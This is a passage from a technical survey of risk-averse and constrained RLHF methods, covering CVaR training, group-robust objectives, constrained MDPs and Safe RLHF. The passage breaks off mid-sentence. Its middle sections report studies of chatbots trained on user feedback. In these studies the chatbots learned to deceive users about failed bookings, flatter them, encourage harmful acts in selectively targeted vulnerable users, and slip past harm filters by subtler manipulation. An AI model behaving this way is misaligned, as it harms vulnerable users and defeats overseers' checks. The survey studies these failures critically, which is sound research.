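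Chaudhary and colleagues lower α to 0.4 for movie reviews and 0.2 for toxic comments, so the training never uses fewer than the worst 52 of 128 responses in the first case or the worst 26 in the second. For movie reviews, α is at 0.4 for only about the last ten of 194 iterations. They present the method as a way to prevent rare but serious failures, but a response in the worst 40 per cent isn't rare.

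RA-RLHF also departs from the CVaR gradient by running ordinary PPO on the responses it keeps. It compares each response's score with the prediction of a second network, the *critic*, which trains on the same responses. Training pushes up the probability of a response that scores above the prediction, so a tail barrier doesn't automatically stop the learning. However, the least bad responses may become more likely, as happened when Zhao and colleagues used a baseline with bad responses while developing RePULSe. The implementation also rescales the advantages to a standard spread, which can hide the size of a very large loss, much as the division in GRPO does.

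The main experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In one task, it received the opening of a movie review, up to 64 tokens long, and had to continue it with positive sentiment. In the others, it had to continue comments from Wikipedia discussion pages or web text without being toxic. A sentiment classifier and a toxicity classifier supplied the rewards and also scored the final models. The table compares RA-RLHF with standard training on the worst test prompts, which for movie reviews meant openings with a sentiment score of −2.5 or lower. Higher scores are better.

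| Task and model | Standard training | RA-RLHF | Training runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 | 3 |
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 | 3 |
| Web text, GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 | 3 |
| Movie reviews, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | −1.51 | −1.11 | 1 |

RA-RLHF did better in every comparison. The movie-review result for GPT-2 is noisy, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51 across the three runs, while the toxicity results vary less. The GPT-J result comes from a single run that covered only 70 per cent of the training data because of a time limit on the hardware.

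The improvement came with slightly worse *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts a fixed piece of text. On positive reviews, GPT-2's perplexity was 47.4 after RA-RLHF and 44.3 after standard training. But this test uses text that people wrote, so it can't show whether the model's own writing makes sense. One prompt describes a film as awful and its plot as stupid, and ends with "The acting". The RA-RLHF model continued "was fantastic and I loved". The classifier gave this a score of 0.69, compared with −1.50 for the standard model's continuation.

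RA-RLHF also raised the average score over all prompts, from 1.01 to 1.24 for GPT-J and from 4.29 to 4.58 for GPT-2 on web text. That's odd, because if both methods had finished learning, the one trained on the average should have had the better average. Perhaps standard training had further to go, or perhaps RA-RLHF moved further from the reference model and accepted a larger KL penalty in exchange for a higher raw score. Either way, some of the gain on the worst prompts may have come from a stronger push towards high scores in general rather than from risk aversion.

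### A model with an adjustable risk level

RA-RLHF needs a separate training run for each value of α. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed training a single model that lets users choose α afterwards. They trace the idea partly to a 2021 robot navigation method that built on IQN and trained with randomly chosen risk levels.

Their method uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's target directly, so it doesn't need to sort responses. A small network predicts a target score for each combination of prompt and α. In each round, the trainers pick prompts, give each prompt an α of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and sample 32 responses to it. The model then shifts towards responses that reach the target or come closer to it.

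The target moves at the same time and, at α = 0.2, settles at the level that one in five responses falls below. The worst fifth is therefore taken from the responses to each prompt, whereas RA-RLHF picks the worst responses from the whole batch.

The model also needs α as an input. Writing the value into the prompt gave weaker control than using it to adjust the model's parameters. In the preferred version, the model has five small sets of adjustments to its attention layers, and another small network blends them according to α. This adds about 1 per cent to the size of a model with 70 million parameters.

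Liu and colleagues tested the 70-million-parameter model on movie reviews, toxicity and a benchmark of harmful requests in 19 categories. They used values of α not used in training, sampled 64 responses to each prompt and averaged the results over five training runs. The models that had supplied the rewards again scored the responses. The table gives some of the results for harmful requests, where a higher score means less harm.

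| Model | Average over the worst 20% of responses | Average over the worst 80% of responses |
|---|---|---|
| RA-RLHF, trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| RA-RLHF, trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| RA-RLHF, trained at the α being tested | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| Adjustable model, set to the α being tested | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model scores very close to models trained separately for each level, but so does the fixed model trained at α = 0.1, in both columns. The model trained at 0.1 even beats the one trained at 0.9 on the average over the worst 80 per cent, where less caution should help. On this benchmark, users would gain almost nothing by making the adjustable model less cautious. Movie reviews do seem to involve a trade-off. Over the worst 80 per cent, the fixed model trained at 0.1 scored 0.79, against 0.91 for a model trained at 0.8, but the standard deviations were about 0.25,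 so this gap is uncertain.

The setting changes how the adjustable model behaves. When Liu and colleagues raised it from 0.16 to 0.46, the model's score on the worst 20 per cent of responses to harmful requests fell from 8.55 to 6.12. They also show how a larger version responds to a user who asks how to poison their boss, with one response at each of four settings. All four responses are refusals, but the one at 0.8 adds that a licensed professional should supervise any attempt to make a lethal poison.

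To check the scorers, Liu and colleagues had a separate language model, Gemma 4, rate the responses for safety. On harmful requests, it rated the separately trained models' responses safer than the adjustable model's in 52 to 56 per cent of comparisons, which fits the small gap in the table. This is evidence that the results don't depend entirely on the reward model, although Liu and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation is still needed.

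Their results for larger models deserve little weight until someone explains or reproduces them, because the scores follow a pattern so regular that separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce it. On the harmful requests, they report 20 scores for RA-RLHF models trained at fixed levels. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, all 20 are exactly 0.05 higher than with the 70-million-parameter model. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, 18 are exactly 0.11 higher and the other two are 0.12 higher.

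Liu and colleagues note that no field has a generally accepted way to choose α, and that studies of energy systems often use values between 0.1 and 0.01. The lowest α they use in training, 0.1, averages over about three of the 32 responses to a prompt. At 0.01, the tail would contain less than one response. A failure that occurs once in a thousand responses would appear in only about 3 per cent of groups of 32.

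## Harm concentrated on a few users

A chatbot's average score combines averages over the model's possible answers to a prompt, over different prompts, over users, and over each user's visits, which may continue for months. A designer who wants to train on the worst cases has to decide what counts as a case, and that decision can matter more than the choice of α.

The objective that Liu and colleagues use for their adjustable model is

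E_x[ CVaR_α( G(x, Y) ) ]

where x is a prompt, Y is a random response to it and G is the reward minus the KL charge. CVaR applies to the responses to a single prompt, and the E in front takes an ordinary average over prompts. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 always ends in a disaster that scores −989, while every other prompt always scores 11. The bad prompt's CVaR is −989 at every α, because all its responses are equally bad, so the objective is always

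0.9999 × 11 + 0.0001 × (−989) = 10.9

Lowering α protects against bad luck within a prompt, but this prompt involves no luck.

Chaudhary and colleagues instead rank the responses from a whole batch together. In this example, CVaR at 5 per cent over all responses multiplies the disaster's weight by 20 and gives 9, and at α = 0.0001 it gives −989. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the prompt-by-prompt version uses the best target η for each prompt, while the pooled version uses one target for all of them. Separate targets can't lower the score, so the pooled CVaR is never higher than the prompt-by-prompt one. Pooling doesn't solve the sampling problem, because a batch of 128 prompts would include the bad one only about 1.3 per cent of the time.

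The weights on prompts matter only if prompts compete for a model's parameters or training time. Horwitz and colleagues note that in their framework, a risk measure over prompts leaves the best policy for each prompt unchanged and affects only the course of training. If a model could adjust its answer to each prompt independently, optimising the plain average would still mean fixing a bad answer, since the fix would make no other answer worse. But real models use the same parameters for every prompt and train for a limited time, so a bad answer to a prompt with a weight of one in 10,000 may never get fixed.

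Pooling conversations also discards information about which user had each one. Suppose every user has 100 conversations. In one system, each conversation has a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster. In another, one user in 10,000 has a disaster in every conversation. The pooled returns have the same distribution, so VaR, CVaR and the entropic measure each give both systems the same score. If the designer averages each user's returns first and then takes CVaR at 0.1 per cent over users, the first system scores about 0.5 and the second −89. Training this way would require knowing which conversations came from the same person.

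### Training for the worst-off group

A coarser option is to divide people into groups and train for whichever group is doing worst. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, analyse the best-known version, MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024. It fits a reward model r_u to each group's comparisons and then looks for the policy with the highest minimum:

max over π of min over u of { E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }

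In CVaR's dual form, an imaginary opponent could multiply an outcome's probability by at most 1/α. Here the opponent can put all the weight on one group, however small, but can't single out anyone within it. The survey *RLHF* (2025) describes a version of this for direct preference optimisation, in which the opponent raises the weight of high-loss groups during training. If the people who send the one-in-10,000 prompt formed their own group, the objective would be −989. If they all belonged to a group containing a tenth of users, the disaster's weight would rise only to one in 1,000.

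Small groups also supply little data. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated an experiment in which most people want positive film reviews and a minority want short ones. MaxMin-RLHF brought the minority close to parity only when the minority supplied at least about 20 per cent of the data. Below that, the minority's reward model was too inaccurate to be much use. Their method learns features of good responses from everyone's data and uses each group's comparisons only to decide how much each feature matters to that group. It raised win rates by up to 20 per cent over MaxMin-RLHF, but it relies on groups sharing some values, and someone still has to identify the groups.

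Comparing reward scores between groups is also a problem. A group's choices determine only the differences between scores in its reward model, so adding 5 points to every score would fit those choices equally well but could change which group appears worst off.

### Pooling people who disagree

Reward models usually learn from everyone's comparisons pooled together. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that pooling lets majority preferences dominate. It reports smaller gaps between groups in a controlled experiment that kept each group's reward signals separate.

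Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose the information costs each high-income student 1 point of annoyance and is worth 20 points to each low-income student. If 80 per cent of users have high incomes, including it raises average welfare by

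0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2

Because 80 per cent of the comparisons favour leaving out the grant information, a standard reward model scores the answer that includes it about 1.4 points lower. The gap would be the same even if the grant were worth 20,000 points to each low-income student.

So training on pooled comparisons does not necessarily maximise even average welfare. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to such comparisons ranks each response by its average chance of beating the alternatives, a voting rule called the *Borda count*. This matches the ranking by average utility if people's disagreements behave like random noise that is the same for every response. But no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average-utility ranking, even from unlimited data. They don't conclude that strong preferences should always win, since it could be dangerous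 to cater to whoever holds the most extreme ones.

Their alternative, *distributional preference learning*, predicts a range of scores for each response. The spread represents disagreement among the people or standards behind the comparisons, so collecting more data does not remove it. A cautious developer can rank responses by a low point in the range, which penalises responses that some raters would strongly dislike.

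They tested this on a dataset in which half the comparisons rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25 per cent of the time. Scoring answers by the average of the predicted range raised that to 32 per cent, while scoring them by the range's 1st percentile lowered it to 13 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66 per cent with either score from the range, against 68 per cent for the standard model. The experiment compared reward models and didn't train a chatbot on them. The method worked because half the raters were told to object to harmful answers, so the data included their objections.

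Horwitz and colleagues handle disagreement differently, with a framework that allows separate risk measures for prompts, sampled responses, groups of people and the rival responses each answer is compared with. Their main analysis applies a risk measure only to the rival responses. It found that safety win rates improved with no significant loss in overall win rate, but this is little evidence about whether the method would protect a minority of users.

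### Users who reward the harm

These remedies assume that people whom the system serves badly will give it low scores. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied users who do the opposite. They call a user *gameable* if harmful behaviour can win that user's approval. Their experiments used language models to play the users, in four settings:

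- In therapy-talk, users describe a problem such as drinking or gambling and want the chatbot to approve of it.
- In booking-assistance, the chatbot tries to book a flight or a table, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error.
- In action-advice, users ask whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking.
- In political-questions, users reveal their own views while asking about a political issue.

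The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that already had safety training. In each round, they collected 160 conversations in a setting, and a simulated user rated the chatbot's responses from 1 to 10. They counted the ten best-rated conversations as thumbs-up and the ten worst as thumbs-down. They then trained the model on both sets with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that needs only a good or bad label for each response, and started the next round with the updated model.

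When every user was gameable, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged violence and drug use, told users that failed bookings had gone through, left out the dangers of risky choices and agreed with extreme political opinions. In one conversation, it told a pharmacist with a gambling problem how to secretly sell medicine from work. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

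Williams and colleagues then made most therapy-talk users non-gameable. Background notes described the gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The model also learned to target users from less obvious clues. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of gameable and non-gameable users, the researchers replaced the notes about gullibility with a favourite colour, and the model learned to target people who liked red. When the opening information was the same for everyone, the model could identify gameable users only from the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of conversations with the rest.

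Selecting extreme ratings for training may help explain how so few users had so much influence. When 2 per cent of users are gameable, a batch of 160 contains about three of them. If they rate encouragement higher than anyone else rates good advice, they can fill three of the ten places among the positive examples, or 30 per cent.

A method that focuses on the lower tail will miss this harm, because the harmed users give high ratings, and it could make the problem worse. Suppose ordinary users rate good advice 8, while gameable users, who make up 2 per cent of the total, rate it 3 and rate harmful encouragement 9. One policy gives everyone good advice, and another differs only in giving the gameable users harmful encouragement. The second policy raises the average rating by only 0.12, but it raises the lowest 2 per cent of ratings from 3 to 8, so a lower-tail method favours it more strongly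 than an average does.

| Objective | Good advice for everyone | Encourage gameable users |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 7.90 | 8.02 |
| CVaR at 2 per cent | 3 | 8 |
| Average rating of the worst-off group | 3 | 8 |

The harmful policy scores only 0.12 points higher on average, but 5 points higher under CVaR and group-robust training. Gameable users are the least satisfied under the good policy, so both methods concentrate on pleasing them. Once the model has learned to exploit these users, they move to the upper tail of satisfaction, and a method such as RA-RLHF drops their conversations from training first. Horwitz and colleagues cite this kind of manipulation as a reason to pay attention to tails, but in a game where the payoff is user preference, the manipulated users' preferences count in favour of the harmful response.

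### Filters that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. The first, mixing standard safety data into every round of training, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy-talk, even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the total.

The second was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, check conversations for harm before they entered training. The researchers tried a simple instruction, a longer set of principles and a five-point harm scale, and also tried using the flagged conversations as negative examples. The filters often reduced the harm, but none was clearly best across the settings. In booking-assistance, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. In therapy-talk and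 political-questions, GPT-4o-mini could recognise most of the final model's harmful responses. The model had apparently learned to produce them from borderline examples that GPT-4o-mini had let through.

Public tests for flattery and toxicity often showed little change after the harmful training, even when every user was gameable. When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not solve the problem in therapy-talk, so the tests would have misled a developer who relied on them.

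The simulations exaggerate in some ways. The booking tool fails every time, and in the action-advice simulation a user who takes the harmful step has a good experience and may rate the chatbot more highly as a result. The researchers did not test on real users. They present the experiments as evidence that targeting can emerge and do not estimate how often it does.

### Later tests with other models

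Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used GRPO instead of KTO, so a single strange response was less likely to enter training just because it scored higher than responses to other prompts. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than other users.

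Selective harm appeared again, but its relation to model size depended on the setting. Larger models were much less harmful in therapy-talk, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. They were more harmful in action-advice (0.81) and political-questions (0.72).

To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually made action-advice more like therapy-talk. Telling the model that it was a therapist alone removed the link between model size and harm. The pattern came close to that of therapy-talk only after they also described users' vulnerability openly and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit warning, but they're also better at noticing and exploiting a user's wish for approval.

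Safety training offers some protection. In therapy-talk, two models without it became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models the same size as those two showed little or no harm. Models could also earn high ratings without harmful behaviour, since asking the user questions tended to raise the score in both advice settings. But a model's behaviour before training poorly predicted its behaviour afterwards. Three of the Qwen models initially treated the two kinds of user the same, and the one with 4 billion parameters ended up more harmful than the two smallest.

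These results support the 2024 finding that models can learn to exploit users selectively, but they don't cover the 2 per cent case, because half the users were gameable. The feedback again came from a language model. All 11 models date from 2024 or earlier, so model size could have a different effect in current systems.

### Approval from real users

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements or lead to actions at odds with the user's values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

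In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and most of these users still held the beliefs and expressed no regret. But the share was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it. The lower tail of user ratings may therefore include harms that users recognise but miss those they don't, because users may rate those conversations highly.

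The comparison can't show that users preferred the risky responses to safer ones, because users rated whole conversations and didn't see alternatives. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model of the kind Anthropic uses in training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite risky responses. Choosing the response it scored highest, from as many as 32, didn't much change the rate of risky ones. This reward model therefore hadn't simply inherited the bias in the thumbs-up data, though it didn't correct the behaviour either.

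OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that training directly on thumbs-up data can produce a model that flatters its users. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April to reduce the flattery, and began a full return to the earlier version the next day. Before the release, the model had done well in offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality. A trial with users had measured thumbs-up rates, choices between pairs of answers and patterns of use. Those measures mostly show whether people like a model, so they were poorly suited to detecting flattery that people enjoyed. The safety tests that could block a release focused mainly on malicious users, and no test in the release process measured flattery.

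This episode is weaker evidence about averaging over users than it may seem, because OpenAI describes a change in the model's general behaviour and doesn't report that the harm fell on a small group. Breaking down the trial results by user would have helped only if the people most at risk had rated the model badly.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that training had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that people come to regret, but it would do less for a user who remains convinced of a delusion.

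OpenAI also promised more personalisation, since one default personality couldn't suit 500 million weekly users. That could help people whose needs differ from the average, but Williams and colleagues warn that a model that adapts to each user can also learn to behave harmfully only with certain people. OpenAI said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations had made flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

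The company also announced plans to change how it decides whether to release a model. It intended to add an optional early testing phase in some cases and give more weight to expert testers' judgement. It committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user trials looked good. It also began adding tests for flattery to the release process, so that flattery could count against a model even if users enjoyed it.

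## Constraints that are themselves averages

OpenAI's commitment to block launches over deception or unreliability, even when user trials look good, treats safety as a limit, so a popular model can't make up for its failures with popularity. Designers can build a limit into training too. A *constrained Markov decision process*, or constrained MDP, records two totals for every episode, a return R and a separately measured cost C, and asks for the policy that solves

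maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where d is the limit. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, gives the example of a self-driving car that has to balance safety, efficiency and comfort.

We can split Policy B's score into a reward of 11 in every episode and a cost of 1,000 in one episode in a thousand, which together give the old score of −989 in that episode. Policy A's reward is 10 and its cost is zero. B's mean cost is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, so a limit of 1 on mean cost allows B, and B beats A because its reward is higher. The two policies tied when reward and cost were combined in one score. Because the limit applies to an average, it also allows a cost of a million once in a million episodes.

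### How a limit becomes a price

A limit of 0.5 rules out B but allows a policy that follows A in half of its episodes and B in the other half. This mixture earns 10.5 at a mean cost of 0.5. The standard way to find such policies uses the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), with λ ≥ 0

Here λ is the penalty for each unit of mean cost above the limit. Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as low as possible. If the policy's mean cost is above the limit, the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by raising λ. If the policy respects the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L = E[R]. The policy with the highest L against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem.

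Now let the opponent choose first. With λ fixed, λd is a constant, so the best policy is the one that maximises

E[R] − λE[C] = E[R − λC]

This is an ordinary expected return with R − λC as the score. Changing the order of the choices could in principle change the problem's value, but *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that it doesn't when rewards are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly inside every limit.

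Their proof depends on mixing policies. For any two policies and any fraction, some third policy has an average reward and an average cost that fraction of the way from the first policy's to the second's. A graph of the best achievable reward against the cost limit therefore never falls below a line segment joining two of its points. A straight line can touch such a curve from above at each point, and the slope of that line is the price. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) credits the basic result to Eitan Altman's 1999 work and shows that it can fail when the agent must also prepare for the worst of several possible environments.

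Suppose there is also a Policy D, which earns 11.5 and has the same disaster twice in a thousand episodes, for a mean cost of 2. Between limits of 0 and 1, replacing A with B adds one point of reward for each extra unit of permitted cost, so the penalty per unit of cost is 1. Between 1 and 2, replacing B with D adds half a point per unit, so the penalty is 0.5. Above 2, the limit no longer matters and the penalty is 0. At a penalty of 1, B's disaster scores 11 − 1,000 = −989, the same as before we separated the cost.

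So a limit on mean cost acts as a penalty whose size depends on the limit. A rare, severe failure can still count the same as a common, mild one, as in any average.

A, B and all their mixtures score 10 when the limit is 0.5 and the price is 1. An algorithm that has the right price could therefore still return A, which is needlessly cautious, or B, which breaks the limit. The blog post compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy does equally well against someone who plays at random, but an opponent who can respond can exploit any strategy except random play. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, from 1996, proves that with one limit, the best policy has to randomise between two actions in at most one situation. Even that much randomness may be hard to defend to the person whose records it put at risk.

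Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, take such ties as evidence that constraints can express goals that no fixed weighting can. In their example, an agent moves between a hub and two rooms and must spend at least a third of its time in each room. It can do this by choosing at random among the permitted moves. But for any fixed weights on the three places, some policy without randomness scores at least as well, even though it always leaves the hub for the same room and so fails the requirement. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, similarly show that no fixed reward function can capture a wider class of goals.

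Calvo-Fullana and colleagues are right about fixed rewards, but this doesn't help much with rare disasters. The constrained optimum still maximises a weighted average, even if other policies tie with it. Their solution is to keep adjusting the weights while the agent is in use, which makes it switch between rooms. They prove that the requirements then hold with probability one, but the requirements concern averages over an endless run. If the limited quantity were 1,000 in every thousandth episode and zero in the rest, its average would still meet a limit of 1.

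### What a separate limit gains

Paternain and colleagues note that limits and weights give the same set of trade-offs, but that a limit is often much easier to specify. A company might know that it can tolerate one deletion of customer records in 10,000 jobs without knowing how many points of speed a deletion is worth. If each deletion counts as 1, the limit is an average of 0.0001 per job, and training can find the matching weight. If engineers picked the weight by hand, they would have to train a model, count its deletions, change the weight and try again.

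The drawback of this convenience is that once a policy is under the limit, making it safer earns no extra reward. With a limit of 2, the best policy is D, although B has half as many disasters and scores only half a point less. A designer who would gladly give up that half point for fewer disasters has to lower the limit.

The usual algorithms alternate between improving the policy at the current penalty weight and adjusting that weight, raising it if the measured cost is above the limit and lowering it if the cost is below. Rare disasters make that measurement erratic. Suppose the model follows B, the limit is 0.5 and each batch contains 100 episodes. About 90 per cent of batches contain no disaster, so the weight falls. A batch with one disaster has an average cost of 10 and raises the weight 19 times as much as a disaster-free batch lowers it. On average the weight moves in the right direction,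 but if a training run happens to contain no disasters, it falls to zero and stays there.

### Stricter limits

A *chance constraint* limits how often the cost of an episode may exceed some threshold:

P(C > c) ≤ δ

If the rule is that the cost may exceed 1 in at most 1 per cent of episodes, B passes easily, and would still pass if its disaster had a cost of a billion. Like VaR, this rule ignores how far past the threshold an outcome goes. It is also a limit on a mean, because the share of episodes over the threshold is the average of a cost that is 1 for those episodes and 0 for all others. The Lagrangian then applies the same penalty to each violation. The designer gains a limit that is easy to interpret and a guarantee that very low-cost episodes can't offset high-cost ones.

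A *CVaR constraint* limits the average cost over the worst fraction of episodes. B's worst 5 per cent of episodes have an average cost of 0.001 × 1,000/0.05 = 20, so B fails a limit of 1. If the disaster happened only once in 20,000 episodes, that average would be exactly 1 and B would pass. In 2017 Yinlam Chow and colleagues published policy gradient algorithms for both chance and CVaR constraints, again with an adjustable penalty weight. They tested the algorithms on online marketing and on a problem of deciding when to stop and accept a cost.

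An *almost-sure constraint* requires the cost to stay within the limit with probability one. The table compares these rules for a policy whose episodes cost either 0 or 1,000.

| Rule | Does B pass? | How often a cost of 1,000 may occur |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost at most 1 | Yes | Once in 1,000 episodes |
| Cost above 1 in at most 1 per cent of episodes | Yes | Once in 100 |
| Average cost over the worst 5 per cent at most 1 | No | Once in 20,000 |
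| Cost at most 1 with probability one | No | Never |

*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gives one efficient planning algorithm that covers mean, chance and almost-sure limits, including versions that must hold at every moment of an episode. It finds a policy at least as good as the best permitted one, but the policy may exceed the limits by a small chosen amount. Matching hardness results imply that no efficient algorithm can offer a better kind of guarantee unless P = NP. The theorem is about planning, which is very different from training a language model.

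In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) try to apply almost-sure limits to chatbots. Each response starts with a safety budget. Every new token uses up some of the budget according to its safety cost, and the system tracks the remaining amount as part of its state. Costs can't be negative, so harmless text never refills the budget. A response that exhausts the budget receives an infinite penalty.

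The infinite penalty turns an average into a strict rule, because any policy with even a tiny chance of running out has an infinite average penalty. But software has to use a finite number. In the choice between A and B, B earns one point more, so the penalty must exceed 1,000 to rule out a disaster that happens once in a thousand episodes, and a million to rule out one that happens once in a million. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that replacing infinity with a large number takes extra theory to justify.

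Their system, InferenceGuard, generates several possible continuations and picks among them without retraining the model. It chooses using either the safety costs themselves or a small network's predictions from the model's internal activity. It reached a safety rate of 91.04 per cent with Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot without safety training, and 100 per cent with Beaver-7B-v3, which had safety training. The first figure is far from "almost surely". The theorem covers a policy that solves the mathematical problem, but a search over a few continuations from an unsafe model may not find a safe one. The 100 per cent score doesn't rule out failures too rare to appear in the test.

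A *shield* is a separate program that checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks or replaces any that could break an explicit rule. In a well-known version that Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described in 2018, engineers derive the shield from a rule in formal logic and a simplified model of the environment. The shield for the coding agent might block every command that deletes customer records unless a verified backup exists. Unlike any risk measure, this would work even if no disk had ever filled up in training and no score had ever penalised a deletion. But someone has to write the rule in a form that a program can check, which is feasible for deleting files and much harder for misleading a user. A shield also permits any action that its model of the environment wrongly predicts will be harmless.

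### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the constrained MDP to training from human feedback. People compared pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also labelled each response as safe or unsafe after checking 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness comparisons were used to train a reward model, and the harmlessness comparisons and safety labels to train a *cost model*. The safety labels give the cost a fixed zero, which comparisons alone can't do, so a positive cost means the response is harmful and a negative cost means it is safe.

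Labellers also agreed with each other more often when asked separately about helpfulness (69 per cent of the time) and safety (67 per cent) than when asked for a single overall preference (62 per cent). Training on the single preference made the model more helpful but reduced harm much less than Safe RLHF did.

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to every prompt to have a cost of at most 0. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to enforce this, so they limited the mean cost instead. During training, the penalty for harm rises when a moving average of the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

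They compared this changing penalty weight with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. The highest and lowest fixed weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the middle ones, 1 and 2, did worse than the changing weight. In theory, a fixed weight at the right level should produce an equally good average. The changing weight may have done better because it settled between the seven values tested, or because training is too short to reach the optimum and adjusting the weight along the way gives a better result in the time available.

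After three rounds of this training, the share of Alpaca-7B's responses that human labellers judged harmful fell from 53.08 per cent to 2.45 per cent, and people also found the model more helpful. That's a large improvement for a method that constrains only an average. Part of it came from new data, because each round added fresh human labels and, from the second round on, the researchers attacked the model themselves to find new training prompts. Many of the test prompts were also designed to provoke harm, so neither percentage measures how often the model gives harmful responses in ordinary use.

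A limit on the mean can also improve other parts of the distribution. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a public dataset with the same two kinds of label, plots the costs of Alpaca-7B's responses before and after Safe RLHF, and the distribution shifts towards lower costs. But the objective doesn't require the worst responses to improve too.

Several later methods still limit the mean but enforce the limit differently. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of one that changes during training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off as the model generates text. HC-RLHF (2025) adds a final check on data held back from training, and accepts the model only if a cautious upper estimate of its mean cost is under the limit. This protects against accepting a model whose mean cost is actually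 over the limit, but even knowing for certain that the mean cost is 1 wouldn't rule out B.

### Safe answers that pay for harmful ones

When safe answers can have negative costs, they can offset harmful ones in the average. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this *safety compensation* in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model gives one answer with a cost of −10 and a harmful answer with a cost of 5, so the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0. The model could even meet the limit by becoming more guarded on questions where it was already safe.

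This happens in practice. Peng and colleagues started from a model whose mean cost was already under the limit while nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the usual constraint didn't make it safer, because the constraint was already satisfied. Their alternative, RePO, replaces each cost with

max(C, 0)

so a safe response counts as 0 however safe it is. In each batch, responses with a cost of 0 or less are trained for helpfulness alone, while the others also receive a penalty for harm. The number of unsafe responses then fell.

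An average of non-negative numbers can be 0 only if all of them are 0, except in cases with zero probability. Peng and colleagues use this to prove that, with no upper limit on the penalty weight, their problem is equivalent to requiring every response to be safe. In an actual run the weight is finite, so a reduction in common harm can still offset rare harm. The change does not affect B, whose harm scores are never negative.

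### A limit on the whole distribution

In March 2026 Chittepu and colleagues replaced the limit on mean cost with a comparison of whole distributions. The ideal behind their method, RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance), is stochastic dominance, with costs no higher than a reference model's at any point along the line from lowest to highest. The constraint that RAD actually uses is

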